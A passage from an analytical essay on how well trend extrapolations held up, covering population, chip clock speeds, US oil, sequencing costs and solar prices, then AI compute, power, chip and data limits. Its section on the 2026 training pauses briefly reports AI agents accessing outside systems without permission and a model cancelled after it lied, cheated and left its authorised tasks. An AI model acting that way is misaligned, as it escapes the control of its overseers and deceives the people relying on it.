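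Starting from too high a growth rate also makes the model predict explosive growth sooner. Its median date for 30% growth was 2043. When Davidson started it from 3.5%, the date moved to about 2075, and when he used 2%, the rate in the richest economies, it moved to 2110 or later. He considered these adjustments rough, but they show how much the original date depended on assuming that a feedback loop was still running more than a century after it had broken. A curve fitted to the past also can't show whether or when the loop will start again.

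### Computer chips

For decades, each new generation of chips had smaller and faster transistors. Chipmakers achieved this with a set of design rules called *Dennard scaling*, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its former size and lower the voltage by the same factor, twice as many transistors fit in the same area, each can switch about 1.4 times as fast, and the heat per square centimetre stays the same.

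The heat from switching is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is the transistor's capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed (how many steps the processor takes per second). With each generation, capacitance shrinks to 0.7 times its previous value, as do the transistor's dimensions. The table shows the change per generation in four situations.

| | Dennard's rules | Clock speed doubles | Voltage stops falling | Voltage and clock speed both stay fixed |
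|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 2 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Heat per transistor | × 0.5 | × 0.7 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| Heat per unit of area | × 1 | × 1.4 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

The industry did not follow even the first column. Borkar, an engineer at Intel, found that clock speeds had doubled every generation instead of rising by the 43% that the rules allow, partly because designers had divided the work into smaller steps, so less work was done in each clock cycle. Heat per unit of area could therefore rise even while voltages were still falling.

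Industry experts from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States wrote the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), which looked 15 years ahead. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) gives the roadmap's clock speeds as 1.7 GHz (billion steps a second) in 2001, 4.0 GHz in 2004, 5.2 GHz in 2005 and 6.7 GHz in 2007. Intel was at least as optimistic. AnandTech reports that the company talked in 2002 of "the 10 GHz space" and demonstrated a processor running at 4.7 GHz.

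Some people then treated the roadmap's targets as part of the trend. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, a chart on the website for one of Kurzweil's books, combines historical data for 1976 to 1999 with roadmap projections for 2001 to 2016, according to its source note. The projections cover more than a third of the chart's period, so anyone who read the whole line as a record of steady progress was relying partly on the industry's targets.

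Two physical limits then stopped the scaling, according to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026). Engineers had difficulty lowering the voltage below about 1 volt, and the insulating layer inside each transistor leaked significant current once it was less than seven atoms thick. Without a lower voltage, raising the clock speed by another factor of 1.4 would have doubled the heat per unit of area, before counting the leakage.

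*Intel stops the clock race* (Silicon Semiconductor, October 2004) relayed reports that Intel had abandoned its 4 GHz Pentium. Intel's fastest processor ran at 3.6 GHz, only 10% below the roadmap's figure for that year. But the roadmap called for nearly twice that speed by 2007, and a decade later many processors still ran at little more than 3 GHz. By 2013 the roadmap projected that clock speeds would grow only 4% a year.

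Transistor counts kept growing at almost the same rate. Manufacturers went from 90-nanometre technology in 2004 to 65 in 2006, 45 in 2008, 32 in 2010 and 22 in 2012, which roughly doubled the transistors per unit of area every two years. Intel and its competitors used the extra transistors to put several processors, or *cores*, on one chip. This helped with work that a program could divide among the cores, but much less with work that had to happen in sequence. Forecasters who extended what they might have called Moore's law were therefore right about transistor counts but wrong about how fast an ordinary program would run.

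Engineers knew about heat, leakage and the voltage limit well before 2004, and Borkar wrote his paper to identify such obstacles. The roadmap also forecast some slowing, with speeds doubling every three years until 2010 and every five after that, instead of every two. Kahng shows a more pessimistic roadmap scenario, "without innovation", in which speeds would double every four years until 2005 and every six thereafter, reaching 3.4 GHz in 2011. Desktop processors ran at close to that speed in 2011, but they had reached it by 2004 and then stopped getting faster in clock speed.

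The central forecast didn't reflect what engineers knew, partly because the roadmap's numbers were targets, some of which required solutions that nobody had yet found. Experts also discounted a real limit because the industry had overcome many supposed limits before, and betting against Moore's law had usually been a mistake.

### Roadmaps and rising research effort

A roadmap's forecast can come true because companies plan around it. A chipmaker can't use a new generation of technology until other companies have developed the printing machines, chemicals and design software for it. If these suppliers all expect that generation in a given year, each has a reason to be ready by then, because a late supplier may lose customers to one that is on time. The 2001 roadmap's foreword describes the roadmap as guidance for an industry trying "to extend the historical advancement" of its technology.

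Companies used the roadmap's dates to coordinate, but they also seem to have raced to beat them. The 1999 edition had set 130-nanometre technology for 2002 and 100-nanometre technology for 2005. Semiconductor Digest reports that chipmakers reached the 130-nanometre target a year early, and the 2001 edition brought the next target forward by two years. We can't tell how much slower progress would have been without a roadmap, because there is no chip industry without one to compare against. But the same document contained the failed forecast for clock speeds, so agreeing on a target evidently wasn't enough to overcome physical limits.

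Keeping the schedule also took more and more research effort, which was not visible in the smooth curve of chip density. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity, measured as the growth rate of density divided by the number of researchers, therefore fell by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017).

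Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to calling this "harder". After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in 1970, so the next doubling added about 32 million times as much density as the first. If this took about 25 times as many researchers (the figure in the version of the paper under discussion), each researcher added more than a million times as much density as before. The objection to the word is fair, but it doesn't affect a forecast of whether the doublings will continue, because keeping them on schedule still requires a growing number of researchers.

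The 18-fold figure is also relevant to the earlier dispute between Yudkowsky and Kurzweil, which depended on how much more research each doubling needs than the last. An 18-fold rise over 21 to 25 doublings is an increase of 12% to 15% per doubling. Kurzweil's answer, that faster engineers would only just keep up with harder problems, requires an increase of 100%. Bloom and colleagues' estimate is therefore strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view of the direction of the effect, at least for transistor density, but it assumes that researchers are the only input.

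### American crude oil

American oil production had been rising for nearly a century when M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, presented a forecast to the American Petroleum Institute in 1956. He reasoned that recoverable oil was finite, so production had to rise, peak and fall. If cumulative production follows an S-curve with ceiling K and early growth rate r, yearly production peaks at Kr/4, when half the recoverable oil has been extracted.

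Geologists estimated the total amount of oil at about 150 to 200 billion barrels. Hubbert calculated that production would peak around 1965 if the lower estimate was right and around 1970 if the higher one was. Raising the estimate by a third delayed the peak by only about five years, so he could predict the date fairly precisely without knowing exactly how much oil there was.

U.S. oil production peaked in 1970 at 9.6 million barrels a day. The date matched Hubbert's higher case, but output was about 17% above the roughly 3 billion barrels a year he had expected. Oil from Alaska, which his estimate didn't cover, slowed the decline in the late 1970s and 1980s. By 2008 production was down to 5 million barrels a day, and Hubbert's method had become a standard example of successful long-range forecasting.

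Then companies learned to produce oil from shale, a rock so dense that oil barely flows through it. They drilled down to the layer, turned the drill sideways to follow it for a mile or more, and pumped in water and sand at high pressure to crack the rock and hold the cracks open. Mitchell Energy had worked out much of the method for natural gas in Texas in the 1990s. High oil prices then led other companies to use it for oil, first in North Dakota and later in Texas. American production passed its 1970 record in 2018 and reached about 13.2 million barrels a day in 2024. A symmetrical S-curve with a total of 200 billion barrels and a peak of 3 billion a year in 1970 gives about 1.2 million barrels a day for 2024, less than a tenth of the actual figure.

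Hubbert treated K, the total amount of recoverable oil, as fixed by geology, but it also depended on price and technology. Some of his defenders say he was forecasting only conventional oil, which did keep declining for decades. That defense supports his geology, but his forecast was still wrong for total U.S. oil production.

Geologists had long known that the shale contained oil, so a forecaster in 1956 could have said that better methods might raise the total. It is much less clear that anyone could have predicted the size or timing of the increase. The government began paying for research on extracting gas from shale in the 1970s, but as late as 2005 most forecasters expected American production to stay low. Hubbert's success in 1970 may even have made the increase harder to predict, because his curve then had a better record than the objection to it.

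### DNA sequencing

The cost of reading a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $7 million in late 2007, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute. The cost halved about every 20 months, close to the pace people associate with Moore's law, and the natural forecast was that it would keep falling at that rate.

Until then, most laboratories had used Sanger sequencing, which reads at most a few hundred DNA fragments at a time on one machine. The new machines fixed millions of fragments to a surface and read them all at once. The large sequencing centres switched to them around the beginning of 2008, and costs fell sharply. The table compares actual costs with two extrapolations.

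| | Actual cost | Forecast from the 2001–2007 trend | Forecast from the 2007–2012 trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2012 | about $8,000 | about $1.2 million | |
| Mid-2022 | about $500 | about $14,000 | less than one cent |

From late 2007 to early 2012, the cost halved about every five months. By the end of that period, a forecast based on the old trend would have been too high by a factor of about 150. Over the next ten years, the cost halved only about every two and a half years, more slowly than before the new machines arrived.

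This was mostly a one-time jump, spread over about four years while laboratories adopted and improved the new method. While it was happening, it looked like a permanent change in the growth rate. A forecaster in 2012 who extrapolated the rate of the previous four years would have done far worse over the next decade than one who started from the new, lower cost and applied the old rate. AI Impacts found that jumps often come with faster growth afterwards, but growth did not stay faster after this one ended.

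People who followed the technology could see the jump coming. The first of the new machines went on sale in 2005, over two years before the machines affected the average cost at the big centres. The institute had also begun funding new methods in 2004, aiming for a $100,000 genome and eventually a $1,000 one. The old trend would not have reached the first goal until about 2018, but laboratories reached it in 2009. The average cost curve showed none of this because it recorded only the method the centres were already using.

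### Solar panels

The inflation-adjusted price of solar panels had been falling by roughly 10% a year since 1980. Two new factors appeared after 2000. Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity for 20 years, and other countries followed with their own subsidies, so demand grew quickly. Chinese companies then built factories on an unprecedented scale.

At first, producers of the very pure silicon that panels require couldn't expand fast enough to meet the new demand, so from about 2004 to 2008 the price of silicon soared and panels stopped getting cheaper. This bottleneck could easily have led a forecaster in 2008 to conclude that the trend was over. New silicon plants opened soon afterwards, just as Chinese panel makers were expanding, and by 2012 panels cost about a quarter as much as in 2008, moving the price from above the long-run trend to below it.

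Farmer and Lafond used solar panels as the main illustration of their random-walk method. With a starting price of about 80 cents a watt in 2013 and a fall of 10% a year in log terms, the method gives about 29 cents for 2023, in 2013 dollars. The typical error after ten years is a factor of about 2.1, so the band runs from 14 to 61 cents. Buyers paid roughly 15 to 30 cents in 2023, depending on the country and the index, or about 12 to 24 cents in 2013 dollars. Those prices are toward the bottom of the band, with the lowest just below it. The extrapolation was fairly accurate even though it used no information about subsidies, silicon or China.

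The International Energy Agency advises governments on energy. In successive editions of its *World Energy Outlook*, the main scenario showed the world's yearly solar installations staying roughly level, but they rose from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to about 100 in 2017 and more than 400 in 2023. The agency replies that these scenarios show the results of existing policies and are not predictions. This is a reasonable description, but many readers used the scenarios as predictions, and almost all the errors were too low.

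The agency seems to have missed a feedback loop. Subsidies increased production, higher production lowered costs, and lower costs led people to install panels with less subsidy or none. A forecaster who assumes that installations depend on today's policies will leave out the last step.

The two forecasts were of different quantities, so they don't by themselves show that extrapolation beat expert judgement. Yearly installations grew by about 50% a year from 2000 to 2010. Extending that rate from 2010 gives about 3,300 gigawatts for 2023, around eight times what was actually installed, while holding installations at their 2010 level gives about one twenty-fifth of the actual figure. Extrapolation was the better guide to both cost and installations, but it was accurate only for cost.

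Someone in 2000 could probably have foreseen that more production would make solar panels cheaper, since this had been happening for decades. The German law and the scale of China's investment were political decisions, and much harder to predict. But a forecaster could have got the price about right without predicting either, because over the long run they kept the existing trend going.

### Comparing the cases

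| Trend | New factor | Result for the old forecast | What people could have known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | Falling births | Far too high, after decades of being too low | The direction, from countries where births had already fallen |
| Clock speed | Limits on voltage and leakage | Far too high | The limits, though perhaps not the year |
| Transistor count | The same limits, and much more research | About right | That effort was rising |
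| American oil | Shale drilling | Right for decades, then far too low | That the oil was there |
| Cost of sequencing | Machines that read millions of fragments at once | Far too high | The machines, about two years ahead |
| Price of solar panels | Subsidies and Chinese factories | About right | That production lowers costs |

In most of these cases, someone had identified the new factor before it affected the curve, but it was less common to know how large it would be and when it would arrive. The best advance information came from measuring the factor itself: birth rates in countries ahead of the average, heat per square centimetre, or the performance of sequencing machines that the big laboratories hadn't yet bought. For clock speeds and sequencing, that information could have corrected the forecast by several years.

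Many companies stood to gain from cheaper panels and denser chips, the two trends that continued, and there were several ways to achieve them, so one method or supplier could replace another. Clock speed depended much more on a single condition, falling voltage, and the population formula depended on births staying high. This difference is a plausible reason to trust some trends more than others, but it comes from looking at the results, and six rows are too few to test it.

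Whether a trend appears to have held can also depend on when someone checks. In 1990 von Foerster's formula was only 5% too low, and in 2008 Hubbert's forecast looked very successful. A forecaster who checked solar panel prices in 2008 would have concluded that the trend had broken, and one who checked in 2013 would have concluded that it had broken in the opposite direction.

These cases don't show how likely a new factor is to break a trend, because people retell them for their memorable outcomes. Hubbert's 1956 paper also forecast that world oil production would peak around 2000 at 12.5 billion barrels a year. Actual production in 2000 was about twice that and still rising. Far fewer people cite that forecast, although it used the same method.

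Suppose that 100 trends each meet a new factor and 20 of them break, but writers describe 16 of the breaks and only 8 of the 80 trends that continued, because little happened in those. A reader who collects the published cases will find that 16 of 24 trends broke, or two thirds, when the true share is one fifth. Admirers of extrapolation can create the opposite bias by collecting trends that survived. To estimate how often trends break, someone would have to select trends and their new factors by a rule that ignores what happened next, then count the breaks among all the selected cases.

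## Chips, power, data and deliberate pauses in AI development

Published forecasts of AI's inputs go back to 2018, so they can be checked against several years of results. They are also easier to score than forecasts of what AI systems can do, because chips, electricity and money mean roughly the same thing from year to year.

### A doubling every 3.4 months

In 2018 the AI developer OpenAI estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems. Its *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reports a 300,000-fold rise between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself the board game Go. Compute doubled every 3.4 months over that period, or grew roughly tenfold a year. From 1959 to 2012, it had doubled only about every two years.

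The main new cause of growth in training compute was the use of more chips. Before 2012, few researchers trained neural networks on graphics processors (GPUs). Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, large projects from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100, and by 2017 new methods let researchers use many more. OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years, but said past trends can't show how long growth will last.

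The trend ended almost immediately. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, a post on LessWrong, reports that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, while the trend implied about ten doublings. Growth then resumed more slowly. The table extends the 2018 trend from AlphaGo Zero, which used about 1.5 × 10²³ operations by OpenAI's figures, and compares it with Epoch AI's estimates for two later models.

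| Model | Forecast from the 2018 trend (operations) | Estimated actual compute | Forecast too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 8.5 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁵ | about 4,000 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 2.6 × 10³¹ | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 50,000 |

These errors are large but not extraordinary for such a fast trend. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also more volatile. If their relationship holds here, a five-year forecast from six years of data would typically be off by a factor of about 1,500. Nothing in their sample grew this fast, so that figure is only a rough guide.

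Calculating the cost of the trend would have shown that it couldn't last. OpenAI put the hardware for the largest runs at a few million dollars and noted that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so absolute limits seemed far away. But if a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years, tenfold growth in compute a year requires sevenfold growth in spending. Starting from $5 million, spending would reach $1 trillion in about six years. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) argued in July 2018 that such growth would soon become unaffordable. Even so, *AI and Compute*, a 2022 report from the think tank CSET, still used the 3.4-month doubling to examine how much longer growth could continue.

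Growth stalled as early as 2018, probably because AlphaGo Zero was unusual. It produced its own training games, and few other methods could make good use of so much compute at the time. Cost doesn't explain the stall, since large companies could have afforded a run ten times the size of AlphaGo Zero.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Measuring from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4 gives 2.9-fold a year, because that period includes the flat years. Both rates are far above the doubling every two years seen before 2012, so OpenAI was right that the trend had changed, but it measured the new trend during an initial burst.

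### A newer model with less training compute

Before GPT-5, each of OpenAI's main models used about 100 times as much training compute as its predecessor. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations to continue the pattern. Instead, it probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in how OpenAI used its compute. In pre-training, a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. In post-training, developers refine it, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers had typically used 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. From September 2024, new post-training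 methods let them cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, the cost of pre-training a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while the cost of post-training stays at $2 million.

Such a saving can't continue for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million becomes $20 million after four months and $200 million after eight, as much as pre-training once cost. Epoch AI therefore expected compute to start growing again, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5.

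OpenAI's own account supports that prediction. It said that it trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas in its largest training run yet, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But the number of GPUs doesn't show whether OpenAI is back on the long-run trend. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 4 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 72 days. At the same rate, 100,000 H100s would perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 72 days, half of Grok 4's total. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 implies about 3 × 10²⁷ operations by September 2026. OpenAI would have needed roughly 13 times as much computation to reach that level, which newer chips, additional chips and a longer run could have supplied.

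The trend in the largest training runs can also differ greatly from the trend in the best models. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute. Fivefold growth a year would have meant a 56-fold increase. Some developers trained much larger models, but these weren't clearly better.

### The supply of chips and the largest data centres

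Epoch AI also estimates the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. Sales by this measure grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since 2024 they have grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. A forecast that extended the 2023 rate to the third quarter of 2026 would have been too high by a factor of about 11.

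Growth may have slowed further within the later period, but Epoch AI finds that this slowdown isn't statistically significant. It may reflect a lull between generations of chips, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Other suppliers' figures are just as uneven. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the total computing power of the Google TPU chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. A single quarter is therefore weak evidence of a change in the trend.

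An older estimate, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found the same nine-month doubling in the computing performance of individual leading AI supercomputers. Their power needs doubled every 13 months and their hardware cost every year. More recent growth has been faster at the largest sites, with the record computing power of a single data centre doubling every seven months from August 2024 to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI. By November 2026, the largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had as much computing power as 1.5 million H100s.

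Because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, forecasters can check this trend against construction plans. If the largest site's capacity kept doubling every seven months, it would be equivalent to about 5 million H100s in January 2028. The largest site Epoch AI expects by then, Meta's Hyperion, should have the equivalent of 3.7 million. If the list of plans is complete, the record capacity will double about every 11 months between November 2026 and January 2028. But companies can still expand sites faster than announced. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach the equivalent of only 1.1 million H100s in July.

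### Epoch AI's four limits for 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) examines whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, which would take the largest training run from 5 × 10²⁵ operations to about 2 × 10²⁹. It estimates how large a run each of four inputs would allow if the other three were plentiful. It treats the inputs as strict bottlenecks, so the lowest estimate sets the limit.

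| Possible limit | Largest training run it allows by 2030 (operations) | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | Single sites of about 1 gigawatt |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | New computing capacity growing 2.5-fold a year |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Little public information |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | Largest known run far below the limit |

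Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit that AI training would reach. The training run it projected for 2030 would use 5,000 times as much computation as the one for Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts. More efficient chips should cut the power needed by a factor of 4, simpler arithmetic by 2 and longer training by 3, or 24 in all. The 2030 run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

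Epoch AI expected American data centres to have about 90 gigawatts of power by 2030, with 60 going to uses other than AI. If one company controlled a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would have about 8 gigawatts, slightly more than it needed. That margin is sensitive to how fast the other uses grow. Epoch AI assumed 8% a year, but the forecasts it consulted ranged up to 11%. At 11%, other uses would take about 69 gigawatts, leaving only 5.5 for the run.

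So far, the power supply for AI has grown at least as fast as the calculation required. The calculation assumed that supply in North America would grow 47% a year from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023, which gives about 8 gigawatts by mid-2026. AI chips worldwide already needed more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put their power draw in the tens of gigawatts. If the United States still had about half of the world's capacity, as Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* assumes, it was using at least 10 gigawatts. The comparison is rough because some figures refer to installed capacity and others to actual use.

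The largest single sites have reached about 1 gigawatt, the bottom of the 1-to-5-gigawatt range that Epoch AI gave for 2030. Grid connections could slow further growth. In 2024, new power plants waited an average of five years to connect to the American grid, transmission lines took about ten years to build, and transformers took up to two years to arrive. Companies that finish a data centre in two years can't wait for a new plant to be connected, so they must find spare grid capacity or generate electricity on site. This has worked for sites of around 1 gigawatt, but it doesn't show that a company could power a 5-gigawatt site the same way.

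**Chips.** In 2024 the scarcest parts of chip production were high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor quickly, and the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor. Memory makers had sold nearly all their production until 2026. Epoch AI projected that the number of new AI chips would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that new generations would make them 44% faster each year. New computing capacity would therefore grow 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year. The measured growth of 2.5-fold is in the upper half of that range.

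By this calculation, the 2030 run would need about 20 million H100-equivalents. If one company could obtain a fifth of the world's stock, that stock would have to reach 100 million. It was more than 15 million in January 2026. If it keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 100 million in early 2028, but growth of 61% a year would be enough to get there by January 2030.

Memory doesn't seem to have limited the newest chips more than processing speed has. Capacity to run AI agents, which depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips, recently grew faster than raw computing power. Demand may still exceed supply, since Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens, the words and word fragments models process, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. A chip shortage could therefore affect the use of AI before it limits the largest training runs.

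Training compute can grow faster than the chip supply for several years, because even the largest training run uses a small share of the world's chips. Training Grok 4 used about 0.4% of the computation that all AI chips in mid-2025 could have done in a year, assuming they ran at 40% of their top speed. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the chip stock 2.5-fold, this share doubles every year. It would reach about 13% by mid-2030 and 100% about three years later, so these two trends can't both continue far into the 2030s.

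Latency would limit training runs even if chips were unlimited, because a run has to perform many steps in sequence. The model processes a batch of data and updates itself before starting the next batch. If a developer spreads a run across data centres on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, each update takes at least 110 milliseconds because signals have to travel round the loop twice. A 300-day run then has time for about 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens per batch, the largest sensible run is about 6 × 10³¹ operations. Based on delays inside data centres, Epoch AI put the lower bound for this limit at about 3 × 10³⁰ operations, still thousands of times larger than Grok 4's run. No training run on record has tested this limit.

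Epoch AI largely left money, a fifth possible limit, out of its calculation. It expected the chips for the 2030 run to cost hundreds of billions of dollars but did not try to settle whether anyone would pay. Spending has since kept up. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. But the five largest cloud and data-centre companies were on course in the third quarter of 2026 to invest more than their operations brought in. They can borrow the difference, so further growth depends more on lenders and investors than it did in 2024.

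Epoch AI's forecast has held up well for its first two years, particularly on chips. Its hardest part is still untested, because the 2030 training run would be about 400 times as large as Grok 4's.

### The shortage of human-written text

*Will We Run Out of Data?*, by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, is the best-known forecast of a data shortage. In 2022 they expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they predicted instead that sometime between 2026 and 2032 the largest training sets would equal the entire stock of public human-written text. They moved the date partly because researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages work about as well as more polished sources, and that models can learn from the same text several times.

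The largest training sets known in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web had about 500 trillion. Developers usually get the best results when they increase a model's size and its training data in proportion. Training on the whole indexed web would therefore take about 30 times as much data, a model about 30 times as large, and about 900 times as much compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, developers would reach that scale in about five years.

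It is too early to say whether the forecast was right, because the period it covers has only just begun and leading developers rarely disclose the size of their training sets. Training compute has continued to grow, which is evidence against a severe data shortage so far. But Epoch AI named a lack of high-quality data as one possible obstacle to larger training runs after GPT-5, so a milder shortage may already have influenced what companies chose to build.

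Better post-training has reduced the need for text. If developers can get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute, and they scale models and data in proportion, they need only about a third as much text (1/√10). If compute grows fourfold a year, this postpones the shortage of text by about 20 months. But reinforcement learning has created a need for problems whose answers a computer can check and for simulated settings in which models can practise. Epoch AI suggests that building these already limits how fast post-training can grow.

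*Synthetic data*, which AI models generate for training other models, could have a larger effect. It works best when checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, a developer can have a model write thousands of programs and keep only those that pass tests. Meta used synthetic data in Llama 3.1 for skills for which good human examples were scarce or expensive. The method is less reliable for work that is hard to check, because errors get through. A model that trains too heavily on such data may get worse.

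The compute needed to generate synthetic training data seems manageable. Epoch AI estimated that a model might generate data good enough for a successor with ten times its training compute if it spent ten times as much computation on each answer. Generating the whole data set would then take about as much compute as training the successor, doubling the total. When training compute grows fivefold a year, it doubles in about five months. But in 2024 nobody had shown that this method worked for pre-training a frontier model. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading AI company will devote 20% of its compute to synthetic data in 2027, but this projection is not evidence that the data will be good enough.

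A model can also do more computation each time someone uses it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work showing that longer reasoning improves success on benchmark tasks. Longer reasoning requires no new human text, but the developer pays for the extra computation with every answer, whereas training is mostly a one-time cost. Chips then replace text as the scarce input.

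These substitutes have clearly helped in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. It is much less certain how far they can replace human text in other subjects. To measure this, a developer would have to use the same total compute to train two large models, one on additional human text and the other on synthetic data, and compare them across many kinds of work.

### Export controls

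A compute trend can change for reasons other than shortages and physical limits. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists tighter regulation and a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for growth to depart from its trend, along with shortages of chips or energy and the automation of AI research.

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Horinger's capacity is equivalent to about 105,000 H100s, which the largest American site reached in September 2024. Alibaba's Zhangbei site had the equivalent of about 130,000 in January 2026, when the record was around 470,000.

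The controls probably contributed to this large gap, since Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend chips. But comparing single sites doesn't show how large the effect was. Chinese companies may spread their chips over more data centres or rent computing power abroad, and American companies might have spent more on AI in any case. To estimate the effect, a researcher would need to know how fast Chinese capacity would have grown without the controls.

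Export controls have had no visible effect on the world's total supply of chips. New computing capacity grew sixfold in 2023, the first full year of the controls. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell other buyers the ones it can't export to China. The controls may therefore change who has the chips without much affecting how many there are, at least until supply catches up with demand.

### The 2026 pauses

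In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training after AI agents gained access to outside systems without permission. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in August in reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

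OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September. It resumed on 1 October after cutting off the models' internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
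| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for upcoming releases | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently, with a successor in November |

Pauses this short would be very hard to see in the trend. Suppose OpenAI's two pauses delayed all its later training runs by their combined length of 25 days. With fivefold growth a year, its training compute on any later date would be about 10% lower than without the pauses. Epoch AI's interval for the growth rate runs from fourfold to sixfold a year, and after one year the higher rate gives 50% more compute than the lower. A pause would have to last more than five months to cut compute in half.

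The actual effect may be smaller still, because a pause in training doesn't stop companies from installing chips. When training resumes, they may have more computing power than when it stopped, and can make up some of the lost time with a larger run. Neither company stopped all its work, and their competitors could continue.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra mainly affected customers. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October, as a major improvement at working without human help. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised tasks. It released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after that decision, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A chart of capability scores by release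 date might show a gap in October, even though OpenAI had already trained the more capable GPT-6.1 Astra. That gap would reflect a delay in access to AI rather than a slowdown in research.

Company leaders have also called for a slower pace across the industry. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators may lead a company to delay a particular model, but they don't limit how much compute it can use.

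Data on inputs such as spending and computing capacity can't yet show whether these calls had any effect. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year. That quarter ended less than three weeks after Amodei's essay appeared. Even if companies had begun ordering fewer chips that month, data centres already under construction would keep adding capacity into 2028.

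## Breaks in measured AI capabilities

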